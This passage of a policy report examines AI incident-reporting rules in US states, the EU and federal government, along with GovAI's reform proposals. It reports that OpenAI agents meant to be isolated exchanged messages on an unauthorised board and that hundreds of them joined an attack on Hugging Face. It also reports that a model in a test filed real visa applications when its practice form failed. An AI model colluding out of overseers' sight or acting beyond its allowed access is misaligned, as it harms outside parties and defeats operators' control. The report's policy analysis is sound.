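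A shorter deadline would have made no difference because the breach did not qualify for reporting. If it had, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it under California's rule, or until 23 July under a 72-hour rule. New York and Illinois use the same triggers as California, so a similar breach would probably go unreported there too.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But GovAI points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

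Other developers learned more from reports that no law required. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published their findings. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. It also found that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. A developer that reads this report can check whether its own agents have a hidden way to communicate. GovAI says these voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

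OpenAI's victim had already made the breach public, so OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by staying silent. Developers have often been slower to disclose without such pressure. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed further breakouts weeks or months after they happened.

The state laws miss informative behaviour that causes almost no harm, as a case at Anthropic shows. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to fill out a practice copy of a government visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. The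 same fault in a model with access to a bank account could be expensive.

### Whether the lessons reach other developers

All three states will summarise incident reports once a year in anonymous, aggregated form. California starts in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. The acts require officials to send these summaries to the governor and legislators, but do not name developers as recipients.

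A yearly summary is a slow way to warn other developers about a fault. Suppose four of them have the same fault, and each has a 5% chance per month of an accident until it hears about the problem. Between them, they can expect 0.2 accidents if they hear after one month and 1.8 if they hear after a year.

It is also hard to make a summary both useful and anonymous when it covers so few companies. If officials remove enough detail to hide which developer had an incident, engineers may not be able to tell what went wrong.

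New York's office does not need a new law to consider rules that would make developers report or publish more after an incident. The act lists "sharing plans and protocols" among the possible subjects. The rules could require a prompt technical warning to other developers, though the act does not.

The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, CAISI, would be the natural federal body to circulate warnings, but collecting reports achieves little without staff to study them. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research.

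### GovAI's proposals

GovAI recommends seven changes to the state and European rules. Two would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face breach would then clearly qualify. If a developer had one serious incident and 30 near misses a year, and each report cost $50,000, its yearly reporting cost would rise from $50,000 to $1.55 million. The increase would be smaller if near misses needed only a short form. But regulators would get enough cases to estimate how often safeguards fail, which they cannot do from a handful of disasters.

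GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A developer that investigates itself spends less and protects its secrets, but it can leave out embarrassing findings. An outside investigator needs access to internal records, as do the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI. Investigating every near miss this way would be wasteful, so regulators would need to choose which ones warrant it.

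Two further proposals would make concealment harder. One would require developers to preserve specified data, and the other would make it easier to tell whose agent had acted. Hugging Face knew it was under attack several days before OpenAI identified the agents as its own. If victims could trace an agent to its developer, more unreported incidents would come to light. In the example with the $1 million fine, raising the rate of discovery from 20% to 60% would make reporting worthwhile at a cost of up to $600,000 instead of $200,000.

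GovAI would also test *safe harbours*, which protect developers from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. This makes reporting less risky without raising fines. But if the protection also covers the underlying accident, a careless developer has less reason to prevent the next one. A rule could instead bar the report from being used in court but let victims sue on other evidence.

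Under the last proposal, once a failure was reported, developers would have to plan how to fix it, regulators would check that they had done so, and the rest of the industry would receive the lessons. In the example of the shared fault, most of the benefit comes from this step.

### Objections from developers

TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* (2025) reports that critics of the first New York bill warned it could slow innovation and fracture national policy. Separate state laws add more to a developer's costs the more they differ. Suppose a developer spends 8 to establish what happened and 1 on each filing. If one investigation is enough for three states, the total is 11, against 9 for a single national report. If each state required its own investigation, the total would be 27. Incident reports are closer to the case with one investigation, since the three states ask for nearly the same information.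 Audits could become expensive if other states copied Illinois but set different standards.

Security is a more serious objection. A collection of reports on how AI systems fail would attract hackers, as the theft of CERT's documents showed. California must therefore restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to see them. Its incident form is also short, so a stolen copy would reveal little. The European report is riskier to store because it includes a root-cause analysis, which also makes it useful. Regulators could reduce the risk by leaving out technical details until developers have fixed the fault.

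To protect trade secrets, the laws let developers redact the documents they publish, but developers must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" trade secrets before they pass a report to other parts of government. New York's office may do so at its discretion. These rules limit what rivals learn, so the competitive loss should be far smaller than when Google hands its search data to competitors. An official could still misjudge what is sensitive.

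Secrecy can also harm safety if the company alone decides what to report. Whistleblower rules give authorities another source of information. In California, employees who deal with critical safety risks may tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even before anything happens that the company must report. Illinois offers similar protection. California's act already requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists this among Illinois' improvements on California. New York's act has no whistleblower rules.

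### Federal reporting, past and future

The United States once had a national reporting duty that covered computing power. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) reports that companies began filing information, including safety test results, in January 2024. The government relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and declined to name the companies covered. Industry groups objected that government reviews would slow innovation.

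President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the states' threshold matches the order's. But the states use it only to decide whom their acts cover, and those acts do not specifically require anyone to report the number or location of their chips.

In September 2026, CNA reported that federal law still did not generally require developers to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but they may not have to disclose a dangerous test result that does not affect investors or customers. A bill before Congress would require AI companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, but by early December there was no sign that it had passed.

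In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the account of this statement mentioned no enforcement mechanism or sanctions. About a week later, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This suggests that no enforceable duty existed yet. Companies may comply anyway, since they have good reason not to anger the White House.

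The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so its deadline would be in early February 2027 if the period began when it was created. On 12 November, it was still working on national reporting standards. It also discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical industries could report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, claims that the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. If that is right, the federal government is moving towards one of GovAI's proposals before it has decided what companies must report.

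Three federal agencies have published a voluntary guide. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the guide defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event that creates a foreseeable risk of such an incident is a near miss. These definitions appear to cover both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications, regardless of how much damage they caused.

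Federal guidance could become binding through state law. California and New York may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules if it is roughly as strict or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard breaks state law if it fails to do so. The October guide may not be strict enough to qualify, but a later version could be. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also matched the state's audit requirements. Without federal audits, large developers would still need to comply with Illinois' rules separately.

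Developers may hire outside auditors sooner under the voluntary White House accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the signatories have promised to do so by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance. A smaller developer outside the accord avoids this cost but has no audit to show customers who ask for one.

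DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late October, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal has not become law. Such disclosures could warn the government of rapid progress that a computing threshold would miss, for example if AI systems found ways to train better models with fewer chips. Publishing them would also show rivals how fast a developer was likely to advance, so in a close race a confidential report to the government would be safer.
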